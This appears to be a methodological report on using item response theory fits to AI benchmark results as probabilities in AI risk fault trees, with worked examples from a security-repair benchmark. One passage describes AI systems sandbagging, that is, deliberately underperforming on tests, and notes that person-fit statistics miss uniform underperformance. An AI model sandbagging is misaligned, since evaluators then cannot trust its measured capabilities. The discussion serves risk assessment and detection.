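# Item response theory as a source of success probabilities in AI risk models

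## Ability, difficulty and the probabilities a risk model needs

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models developed in educational testing. A psychometrician uses a record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. Those two numbers determine the probability that a given test-taker answers a given question correctly. People who evaluate AI systems now use the same models, treating AI systems as the test-takers and tasks as the questions.

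Risk analysts need probabilities of this kind. To estimate how likely an AI system is to cause some harm, or to help a person cause it, they break the harm into steps and estimate how likely a system of a given capability is to complete each one. These estimates often come from a panel of experts. A curve fitted to thousands of test results may be a more reliable source, but that has to be tested empirically.

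### A small fault tree

Engineers draw such a breakdown as a fault tree. The harm is at the top and is called the "top event". The events that could bring it about are below it, connected by gates. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below the gate happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it does. The lowest events in the tree are called basic events, and their probabilities have to come from outside the tree.

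Suppose the top event is that an attacker steals a company's customer records. The attacker must get into the network AND copy the records out before anyone notices. They can get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password OR by exploiting a flaw in a server. Suppose these three basic events have invented probabilities of 30% for the trick, 20% for the exploit and 50% for copying the records out, and that the two ways in are independent. The chance of getting in is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%, and the chance of theft is half of that, 22%. Now suppose an AI system raises the exploit's probability from 20% to 60%. Once someone has supplied that 60%, it is easy to calculate that the chance of getting in rises to 72% and the chance of theft to 36%.

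The 50% in this example is a conditional probability, the chance of copying the records out given that the attacker is already inside. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the general rule that each event in a sequence needs a probability conditional on the events before it. The handbook also describes how engineers can combine probabilities by simple approximations, such as adding up the inputs of an OR gate, because component failures tend to have probabilities below 0.1. AI analysts mostly can't do this because their probabilities are too large. In the second version of the example, adding would give 30% + 60% = 90%, but the right answer is 72%.

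Fault trees came to AI from nuclear power and aerospace. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, name the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the method. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) documented it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*. An early AI example is *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), whose top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more capable than people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists fault trees among the techniques for building AI risk scenarios, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to attacks on computer systems.

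AI risk modelers have adopted the method, but they lack the failure data that engineers use with it. NASA advises engineers to develop a tree at least down to the level where failure data exist, and such data exist for valves and pumps. An AI system released last month has test results but no record of real attacks. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) indicate that a capability exists but do not measure how likely it is to be used in practice or how much harm would follow.

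That verdict conflates two separate gaps. The first is between a system's benchmark score, such as 40% solved, and the chance that it completes a particular step. The second is between being able to complete a step and somebody actually trying it and causing harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) writes a simplified harm scenario as the product of the probability that the capability exists, the probability of misuse given that capability, and the probability of harm given misuse. IRT can help only with the capability side, because even a curve that fits the benchmark results well contains no information about whether anyone will attempt the attack.

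### From a table of results to a curve

An analyst who can run the system on the exact step being modelled a few hundred times can estimate its probability of success by counting the successes, without IRT. IRT is for cases without such data, where a new system has not yet tried the step or nobody can run the step because it would be illegal, dangerous or too expensive.

Item response models are fitted to a response matrix, a table with a row for each system, a column for each item (one task or question) and a pass or fail in each cell. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) illustrates this with 100 language models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Real matrices vary widely in size. *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists 134 rows by 500 columns for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, but only 8 by 40 for Cybench,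 a set of hacking exercises that is much closer to the harms that risk models deal with. In such matrices, a row is often a language model together with its scaffold, the tools, prompts and control software that turn the model into an agent, so the estimated ability belongs partly to the scaffold.

Simple averages can mislead because a system's average score depends on which tasks it attempted, and a task's failure rate depends on which systems attempted it. *DARE* (2026), a study of software repair, defines difficulty as the share of agents that failed a task, and notes that the resulting levels hold only for one population of agents. If only weak agents tried task A and only strong ones tried task B, and half failed in each case, the two failure rates are identical even though B is harder. This is a practical problem when results are missing. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the results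 matrix for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench is 88.8% full, and the missing results are not random, because older models, which tend to be weaker, were tested on a smaller and earlier set of problems.

IRT deals with this by fitting systems and items together. The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, both on one scale, and sets

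P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A system one logit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a system one logit below it succeeds 27% of the time. In the Rasch model, every item's curve has the same shape, and raising b shifts the curve to the right.

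The two-parameter model lets the shape vary as well:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The new number a is the item's slope, which psychometricians call discrimination, a word that forecasters use for something else. When the slope is large, nearly all systems with ability just below the difficulty b fail the item, and nearly all those just above it succeed. When the slope is small, the probability of success rises gradually with ability. Some textbooks write the same curve with an intercept d, as σ(aθ + d), in which case b = −d/a.

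The three-parameter model adds a floor c for lucky guesses:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

A system that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question is right about a quarter of the time, so the floor c should be near 0.25. The probability of success at θ = b is then halfway between the floor and 1, which is 62.5% rather than 50%. Hardly anyone writes a working exploit by accident, so a floor near zero is the natural choice for that kind of task.

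| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch | Two-parameter, a = 2 | Two-parameter, a = 0.5 | Three-parameter, a = 1, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 27% | 34% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 38% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 62% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 73% | 91% |

The two middle columns imply that which of two items is easier can depend on the system's ability. Suppose two items have equal difficulty, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. A system one logit above them finds the steep item easier (88% against 62%), while a system one logit below finds it harder (12% against 38%). So which of two attack steps is the bottleneck can change as AI systems improve, a possibility that a Rasch model rules out by assumption. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on security flaws, the Rasch and two-parameter models ranked agents almost identically,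 with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the Rasch version kept 16 of the 20 tasks that the two-parameter version had selected for testing. This supports using either model for a leaderboard, but a fault tree needs the probabilities themselves, and two models that rank agents identically can still give the same step different probabilities, such as 88% and 62%.

*Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces these models to human testing in the 1960s. Georg Rasch published his model in 1960, and the two- and three-parameter models followed in 1968 in work by Frederic Lord, Melvin Novick and Allan Birnbaum. John Lalor and colleagues brought the method to natural-language processing in 2016. *Psychometric Modeling with IRT*, a set of course materials, describes two traditions that continue the split between the founders. The Rasch tradition treats the separation of ability from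 difficulty as a precondition of measurement, while the Lord and Birnbaum tradition treats IRT as a flexible toolbox for building tests. A test designer in the Rasch tradition can discard an item that fits the model badly, but a risk analyst can't discard an attack step for that reason, because the step is still part of the attack.

### How the numbers come out of the table

Nobody observes ability (θ) or difficulty (b) directly, so software estimates them from the matrix of passes and fails. It starts from arbitrary values and computes the probability of each result in the matrix. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Multiplying them assumes local independence, which means that for given ability and difficulty, success on one item carries no information about success on another. The software then adjusts the abilities and difficulties to increase the likelihood and stops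 when no adjustment increases it further.

In the Rasch model, if every system has faced the same items, two systems with the same number of successes get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, proves this. It also proves a converse, that among models in which the success probability depends only on the difference θ − b, the Rasch model is the only one where the total score contains all the information the data hold about ability. Anyone who ranks AI systems by average score is therefore relying on the Rasch model, usually without having checked that it fits. In the two-parameter model, the right summary is a weighted score in which steeper items count for more.

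When fitting the model, Rasch treated each ability θ as a separate unknown number. The more common approach now treats abilities as draws from a population, estimates the shape of that population along with the items, and averages over it. Chen and colleagues show that the two approaches approximate each other as the numbers of test-takers and items both grow without limit. A school exam comes close to that condition, but an evaluation of eight systems on 40 hacking exercises does not.

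The resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Analysts therefore choose the zero by convention, for instance by setting the average ability to zero. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes gives the same probabilities. An ability of 1.2 in one fit therefore can't be compared with an ability of 1.2 in another unless the fits share items or systems that link the scales. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the logit scale to degrees Celsius, where only differences are meaningful, not ratios, so a system at 2 is not twice as able as a system at 1.

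When no system solves an item, the data put a rough lower limit on its difficulty b but no upper limit, because a higher b always fits the failures better. Any finite estimate of b therefore depends on an added assumption, such as how difficulties are distributed across items. Items that no system solves may be the ones of most interest in risk work.

### A worked fit: CWE-bench

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a large set of security results. In each of the benchmark's 250 tasks, an agent receives a real open-source code repository into which the researchers have inserted security flaws, plus a description of the system and the threats it faces. The agent must fix the flaws without being told what kind they are, where they are or how many places need repair. A patch passes only if an automatic check finds that the known exploits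 no longer work and that the software still does. Eleven agents, each a recent AI model in a scaffold, made four one-hour attempts at every task, for a total of 11,000. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of its attempts.

Each cell has four attempts, so the data are counts of successes from 0 to 4. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues treat the attempts as independent, each with a σ(θ − b) chance of success. They set the average ability to zero and estimated margins of error by repeating the fit 300 times on resampled data. The agents fall into three tiers, with predicted chances of success of 77%, 61% and 42% on the task of median difficulty. These three numbers are enough to predict success at other difficulties. If a tier's chance on the median task is p, its chance on a task one logit harder is σ(ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1).

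| Tier of agents | Chance on the median task | The same in logits | Chance on a task one logit harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top: Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 1.21 | 55% |
| Middle: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% | 0.45 | 37% |
| Lower: the other five | 42% | −0.32 | 21% |

The success probabilities on the median task come from the published fit, and the other figures are calculated from them. Making the task one logit harder lowers the probability of success by 22 percentage points for the top tier, 24 for the middle tier and 21 for the lower tier. The drops differ because the curve is steepest near 50% and flattens towards both ends. The top tier's odds of success are about 4.6 times the lower tier's on every task. This constant ratio is an assumption of the Rasch model, so it would appear in the output whatever the data looked like.

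Sixty-six of the 250 tasks have a fitted difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even this agent should fail them more often than not. The 95% interval for this count is 48 to 78. Even with eleven agents and four attempts each, that leaves a range of 30 tasks, more than a tenth of the benchmark.

These numbers might be usable in a fault tree. In the tree for stolen records, the event "the server has a flaw" could have a basic event below it, "the company's AI auditor failed to repair the flaw". On a task one logit harder than the median, the probability of that failure would be 45% for a top-tier auditor and 79% for a lower-tier one. But there are several obstacles to using the fitted model this way.

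An attempt counts as a failure if the model's provider blocks the request, for example with a safety filter, so the fitted ability reflects both the model's skill and what the provider allows. An attacker who bypasses the filter, or runs an open model without one, is using a different agent from the one whose ability appears in the table.

The agents also differ in ways that a single θ cannot capture. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. Their average scores are close (64% and 67%, respectively), and the Rasch model predicts nearly equal numbers of mixed results for two agents of nearly equal ability. Chance could account for some of the difference. The difference matters to an attacker or defender who can try again, because Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79% of the tasks at least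 once in four attempts and GPT-6 Astra solved 73%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues present the fit as another view of their results, and it works well for that purpose. They fitted the curves to all the results and held none out for testing. The fit also doesn't show whether a new task is "one logit harder" than another, so someone still has to work out where a new repository or a real attack step belongs on the scale.

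### What makes a predicted probability good

Whether a set of curves predicts well depends on what "well" means, and the usual measures disagree more often than one might expect.

Predictions are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the prediction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the score. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It is calculated by grouping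 predictions with similar values, finding the gap between the average prediction and the observed success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each group.

Suppose two out of ten attempts succeed. Forecaster A gives the two successes a 90% chance of succeeding and the eight failures a 60% chance. Forecaster B knows only that about one attempt in five succeeds, and gives every attempt a 20% chance.

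| | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Forecaster B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

A ranks the attempts perfectly but is badly calibrated, with an average prediction of 66% when only 20% of attempts succeeded. B gives every attempt the same 20% probability, yet has the better Brier score. A is more useful to someone choosing which AI system to buy, but its predictions would distort a fault tree, because an AND gate multiplies the probabilities the analyst enters and so compounds their errors. If five independent steps each have a 70% chance of success and the analyst enters 80%, the estimate for the whole chain is 33% instead of 17%. This can happen even when the steps are ranked perfectly by difficulty. B's 20% is correct on average but may be far off for the particular step in the tree. A risk model needs predictions that are calibrated and that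 also vary with the step.

AI evaluators can check IRT's predicted probabilities more directly than the people who invented IRT could. A pupil who has seen a question remembers it, so a tester observes only a single pass or fail, never that pupil's probability of success. An AI model that keeps no memory between runs can take the same item repeatedly, and as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, its success rate over many runs estimates the probability itself. Evaluators can then compare this estimate with the IRT curve. With only four runs, however, the observed rate for a task can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and if the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 25 percentage points. Pooling a hundred such tasks reduces the standard error of their average to 2.5 points, but that average can match the average prediction even when half the predictions are too high and the other half too low.

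## What a response curve must satisfy to stand in for a basic event

Even when fitted curves pass a check of this kind and give well-calibrated predictions for single tasks, multiplying those predictions along the steps of an attack can give a badly wrong answer. It therefore matters which assumptions the multiplication relies on.

### The chain formula

Take an attack that succeeds only if all its steps succeed, and a system of known ability θ that attempts it. The rules of probability give

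P(all steps | θ) = P(step 1 | θ) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded, θ) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2 succeeded, θ) × …

This is true of any attack. If local independence holds for the steps, earlier successes carry no information beyond what θ and the difficulties already contain, so the conditions "step 1 succeeded" and so on drop out. If each step i also has a difficulty bᵢ on the same scale as the benchmark's tasks, its probability is σ(θ − bᵢ), and the chain becomes

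P(all steps | θ) = σ(θ − b₁) × σ(θ − b₂) × … = Π σ(θ − bᵢ).

Using θ here requires two further assumptions. The first is that the system follows the same response curves as the systems used in the fit. The second is that the ability measured in the test matches the ability the attacker will have, which requires the same number of attempts, the same tools and computing power, and the same degree of cooperation from the model.

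We can try this with numbers from the Rasch fit to CWE-bench, a benchmark of security repairs. Suppose a chain has three steps, with difficulties 0, 0.5 and 1 logit above that of the benchmark's median task.

| Tier of agents | Step 1 (median) | Step 2 (+0.5) | Step 3 (+1) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 77% | 67% | 55% | 28.5% |
| Middle | 61% | 49% | 37% | 10.8% |
| Lower | 42% | 31% | 21% | 2.7% |

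The top tier's chance of success is 1.8 times the lower tier's on the median task alone, and more than ten times the lower tier's on the chain. These percentages illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate the success of any attack, because the model was fitted to repair tasks, the three difficulties are arbitrary, and nobody has shown that attack steps belong on the same scale.

### Placing a step on the scale

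If no system in the fit has tried an attack step, the step's difficulty has to be estimated from tasks that somebody judges to be similar. People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, face a similar problem. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched such an argument that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with hacking. They rely on proxy tasks, which are hacking exercises on which evaluators can test the model, and count them as adequate if they require much the same steps as the real attack or predict success at it for some other reason.

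A response curve that stands in for a basic event has to meet a higher standard than a proxy in an inability argument. Evaluators making an inability argument only have to show that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. They can therefore set cautious pass marks, and the argument still holds if the proxy overstates the danger. A fault tree needs an accurate probability, so overstating the danger is as much an error as understating it. Goemans and colleagues kept their threshold for acceptable risk qualitative because they thought that tying evaluation scores to a numerical threshold would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". Their objection concerns the link between the test and the real step, so the large improvement in models since 2024 doesn't answer it.

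Intuition about difficulty seems to be a weak guide. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. An expert who judges an exploit to be "about one logit harder" than some benchmark task is making a similar guess, probably with less evidence.

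The step may also fall in a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no tasks. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted Rasch models to 25 benchmarks and found wide gaps in many of them. They also proved that if a system improves only within such a gap, the benchmark can miss the improvement completely, however often evaluators repeat the runs. A fitted curve still gives a probability for a step inside the gap, but that probability comes from the assumed S-shape and from results on easier or harder tasks.

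A response curve fitted to a benchmark can still be used if real attacks differ only in containing more hard steps. *Intervention*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, calls this covariate shift. The system's chance of success on any given item stays the same, so the analyst can read the same curve at a higher difficulty. The chapter uses the term concept drift for cases where the chance of success on the same item changes. Reweighting can't correct for that, so evaluators need new data or an explicit model of the change. A curve fitted to exercises in which nobody reacts to an intruder could easily face concept drift on a live network whose defenders do react.

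### Local independence

Local independence allows strong systems to tend to succeed at every step and weak ones to tend to fail at every step, since θ accounts for this pattern. But among runs of equally able systems, success at one step must be statistically independent of success at the others.

The steps of a real attack often affect one another. Setting off an alarm on the way in makes it harder to copy the records out, while getting in with an administrator's password may make the remaining steps easy. Benchmarks tend to remove these connections by design. CWE-bench, for example, runs every attempt in its own isolated container, so nothing an agent does in one task affects the next. A good fit to such data is therefore weak evidence that local independence would hold between the steps of one attack.

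The error can be large. Suppose the three single-step rates for the lower tier (42%, 31% and 21%) are exactly right, but the analyst knows nothing about how the steps depend on each other. The chance of completing the chain could then be anything from 0 to 21%. It is 21% if the hardest step succeeds only in runs where the other two also succeed. It is zero if every run fails at some step, which is possible because the three failure rates add up to more than 100%. The chain formula gives 2.7%, and only the assumption of local independence justifies choosing that value from the range.

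Evaluators can reduce the problem by building each item to start where the previous step ends. If the item for "copy the records out" begins with the system already inside the network, the success rate on that item is the conditional probability needed for the chain rule. But the evaluator chooses a single starting state for each item, while real break-ins leave intruders in many different positions.

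If failures cluster in the same runs, multiplying the success rates of a task's parts underestimates the chance that all of them succeed. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of varying length. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of attempts at short tasks and 22% of attempts at long ones. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, the long-task rate would be 33%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to persistent errors, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But if each part's overall success rate is 75.8%, this clustering would raise the long-task rate above 33%, up to 75.8% in the extreme case where all four parts succeed or fail together. Something else must have lowered the rate, such as later parts being harder than earlier ones. The factor of four is also doubtful, because the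 short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and the long ones 30 to 120 minutes. A factor of 5.4 would be enough to give 22% under independence.

### One curve for every system

The chain formula describes a system by a single number, its ability θ, so two systems with the same θ must have the same chance of success at every step. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when groups of test-takers with equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly. For AI models, the groups might be model families. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the effect as one in which a model's architecture influences its result directly, rather than through ability.

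Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort their 250 tasks into ten classes of security weakness and find that the leading agent varies by class. Among the four top agents, whose fitted abilities have overlapping margins of error, Claude Opus 5.5 leads three classes outright, GPT-6 Astra three, Gemini 4 Argon two and Muse Wonder one. Each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so some of this variation is surely due to chance.

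Other kinds of test also suggest that different tasks draw on different abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), by its own account the largest item response theory study of safety benchmarks, covers 192 models and 5,255 items on harmful compliance, over-refusal and truthfulness, and finds that no single safety ability can summarise them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) suggests that checking a proof may draw on a different ability from writing one. It would be surprising if writing a deceptive email and exploiting a memory error were more alike than checking and writing a proof.

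Suppose a system's overall ability equals the difficulty of every step, so the single-θ model gives each step a 50% chance of success and any two-step chain 25%. If the system is in fact one logit better than its overall ability at deceiving people and one logit worse at exploiting software, a chain of two deceptions succeeds 53% of the time, a chain of two exploits 7%, and a chain with one of each 20%. An analyst could give the system a separate θ for each kind of step, but would need enough items of each kind to estimate them.

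### The attacker's conditions

A fitted ability describes a system under particular test conditions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes an observed score as a function of the model's ability, the prompting or agent protocol, the compute budget and the scoring procedure, plus an error term. The same model can therefore score differently if the protocol, budget or scoring procedure changes.

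CWE-bench gave each agent high reasoning effort, a time limit of one hour and no internet access beyond the connection to its own model. A determined attacker could give the agent a week, internet access and better tools. Goemans and colleagues add that a state might train the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities, which outside evaluators can't imitate. Many attackers would also work alongside the model, so the relevant ability would be that of the person and the model together. Other attackers may have fewer resources than the evaluators did. For example, an amateur is unlikely to build a scaffold as good as a professional test team's.

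A separate problem is that an AI system may sandbag, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which makes its fitted θ too low. IRT offers a partial check through person-fit statistics, which measure how well a system's pattern of successes and failures agrees with its fitted ability. Solving hard tasks while failing easy ones, for example, suggests sandbagging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that such statistics caught at least 80% of cases in which models were instructed to underperform selectively. They would not detect a system that held back evenly, with results like those of a system one logit weaker, because those results would fit the lower ability estimate.

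### How an error in ability affects the chain

Each of these mismatches can leave the analyst with the wrong θ, and the chain formula makes it possible to work out how much that matters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P = Σ ln σ(θ − bᵢ).

The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). Writing pᵢ for the success probability of step i, this gives

d ln P / dθ = Σ (1 − pᵢ).

The chain's sensitivity to an error in θ is therefore the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. For the three-step chain, it is 0.23 + 0.33 + 0.45 = 1.01 for the top tier, 1.54 for the middle tier and 2.06 for the lower tier. Weaker systems have smaller chances of completing the chain, and an error in θ changes those chances by a larger factor. Raising every difficulty by some amount has the same effect as lowering θ by that amount, so the formula also applies when an analyst sets every difficulty too low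 by the same amount. In a two-parameter model, each term is multiplied by the step's slope, giving aᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

A half-logit error in θ is about two-thirds of the distance between neighbouring tiers in CWE-bench, so it is not extreme. For the lower tier, the sensitivity of 2.06 means that this error changes the chain's probability by a factor of about e^(0.5 × 2.06) = 2.8. The exact factors differ a little because the curves bend. Half a logit more ability raises the probability from 2.7% to 7.0%, a factor of 2.6, and half a logit less lowers it to 0.9%, a factor of 3.0. The same error changes the top tier's probability of 28.5% by a factor of only 1.5 upwards or 1.8 downwards.

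The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. A chain of 30 equal steps, each with an 88.7% chance, has the same 2.7% overall probability as the lower tier's three steps. But its sensitivity is 3.4 instead of 2.1, and a half-logit error shared by all the steps raises the total by a factor of about 4 or lowers it by a factor of about 8. NASA's advice to develop a fault tree down to the level where data exist therefore has a drawback here. Smaller steps may resemble benchmark tasks more closely, but an error they all share enters the product more times.

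Uncertainty about θ also needs care because all the steps share θ, so a system that turns out better than expected at one step is likely to be better than expected at all of them. The correct procedure is to multiply the step probabilities at each possible value of θ and then average the products over θ. Suppose the lower tier's true ability is equally likely to be one logit above or one logit below the estimate. The chain succeeds 15.2% of the time in the better case and 0.3% in the worse case, so its probability is the average, 7.7%. An analyst who first averages each step over the two cases (44%, 34% and 25%) and then multiplies gets only 3.8%, and one who ignores the uncertainty gets 2.7%. Under an OR gate, averaging each route separately instead overstates the chance that at least one works.

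### Two readings of a fitted 30%

Even with θ known exactly, a fitted probability of 30% can mean that the system succeeds in 30% of its runs on this particular task. It can also mean that the system solves 30% of the tasks with this fitted difficulty, perhaps solving the same ones every time and always failing the others.

Psychometricians have known about this ambiguity for decades. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) reviews its history in human testing. On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, the probability describes one person's answer, which could vary between occasions. On the random-sampling interpretation, it is the share of people of a given ability who would answer correctly, even if each of them would answer the same way every time. Because Holland was concerned with samples of people, an analyst with one AI system and many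 tasks has to adapt the sampling interpretation from people to tasks.

Work on AI uses both meanings. Sun and colleagues define a model's performance curve as its expected success on items of a given difficulty, which describes a group of tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's result on a single question as a random draw with a probability set by its ability, and uses the same equation for the expected score on a set of questions. Using one equation for both doesn't affect the average score, because both meanings give the same average. If the evaluators ran each task only once, the likelihood is also the same under both, so one can't tell from the fit which is correct.

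The difference matters when an attacker can retry a task. If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. If the system instead always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, the chance is still 30% after five tries. Intermediate cases depend on how much the true success rate varies between tasks. If the rate has mean m and variance v, the chance of at least one success in two tries is 1 − (1 − m)² − v. For m = 30%, v can range from 0, where all tasks have the same rate, to 0.21, where every task has a rate of either 0 or 1.

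| Tries | Every task has a 30% rate | Half the variance is between tasks | Each task always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 53% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 69% | 30% |

The middle column assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

The gap widens over a chain of steps. If the lower-tier system gets four independent tries at each of the three steps, its chance of completing the chain rises from 2.7% to 42%. If it instead always succeeds or always fails at a given step, retries don't help and the chance stays at 2.7%. Both numbers are compatible with the same fitted abilities and difficulties. The 42% figure also assumes that the attacker can tell when a step has failed and that a failed try doesn't alert anyone, which is often unrealistic.

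Repeated runs can distinguish the two readings, and the four attempts per task in CWE-bench give some indication. If GPT-6 Astra had a 64% chance on every task, matching its average, it would solve about 98% of tasks at least once in four attempts. It solved 73%. That gap is not decisive, because the Rasch model allows tasks to differ in difficulty and so also predicts less than 98%. Comparing agents is more informative, because in a Rasch model with independent attempts, the abler agent is more likely to solve any given task at least once in four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed only 57.6% of its attempts, yet it solved 184 tasks at least once, compared with 182 for GPT-6 Astra.

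A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, but GPT-6 Astra should have been ahead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Astra, whose results on each task look closer to all successes or all failures. Blocked requests could be part of the cause, since a filter that blocks a task once may well block it again. An analyst who needs the probability of success within several tries has to estimate it from repeated runs of the same system.

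### A fixed benchmark and the wider class of tasks

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* observes that people report a benchmark score because they expect it to generalise, and almost never because they care about those particular items. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a system's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of the two can be nearly equal, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from that universe. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

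A basic event almost always concerns a task outside the benchmark, so the wider uncertainty is the relevant one. More runs on the same questions reduce the uncertainty from inconsistent answers, but only more questions reduce the uncertainty from which questions were sampled.

NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the Rasch model with difficulties treated as random draws. These models separate the variation in results between questions from the variation within each question, and that split determines how much a retry helps. NIST illustrates this with two task sets from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Results on "Penguins in a Table", a set of questions about simple tables of data, were more consistent within each question and varied more between questions. "Formal Fallacies", where the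 task is to judge whether arguments are logically valid, showed the opposite pattern. A second try would leave the 83% unchanged in the extreme version of the first pattern, where each question always gets the same result, and would raise it to 97% in the extreme version of the second, where every try has the same independent chance of success.

For an attack, how this distinction applies depends on how the attacker chooses targets. Someone set on robbing one particular company faces one fixed set of tasks, and if the AI system can't do them, trying again may not help. Someone who will rob any company draws new tasks from the wider class with each target. With a 2.7% chance per target and 100 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is over 90% on either reading of the curve. But the tasks must be different enough to count as independent, and a hundred companies running the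 same well-defended software may count as only one target.

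## Simulation and factor studies of ability and difficulty estimates

The chain formula treats abilities and difficulties as known, but in practice both are estimates. With real test results, researchers can't check how far an estimate is from the true value, so they run simulations. They choose true abilities and difficulties, generate artificial passes and fails from them, fit an IRT model to these results and compare the estimates with the true values.

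### Recovering known values

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, ran an easy version of this test. One scenario simulates eight security products tested against six types of attack, with a third of the pairings missing and one inferior product facing only easy attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, while a two-parameter IRT model recovered the order perfectly. In each of 150 other conditions, the model's average correlation was at least 0.993. But Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter model used to fit them, and gave each product 500 trials against each attack it faced, for about 16,000 results in all. By comparison, the 8 by 40 matrix for the hacking benchmark Cybench has only 320 cells. Kang's correlations also measure only ranking, not calibration.

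Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. They simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks.

Marginal maximum likelihood, the common approach, averages over a population of abilities, usually assumed to follow a bell curve. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of random sets of parameters, favouring those that fit the data and the prior assumptions well. Variational inference avoids this slow sampling by fitting a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the one MCMC samples from. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) introduced the neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which trains a pair of neural networks to estimate the model's ability and the item's parameters. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT*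 (2026), these parameters include a guessing floor and a ceiling that can keep even a very able model's chance of success below 100% on some items.

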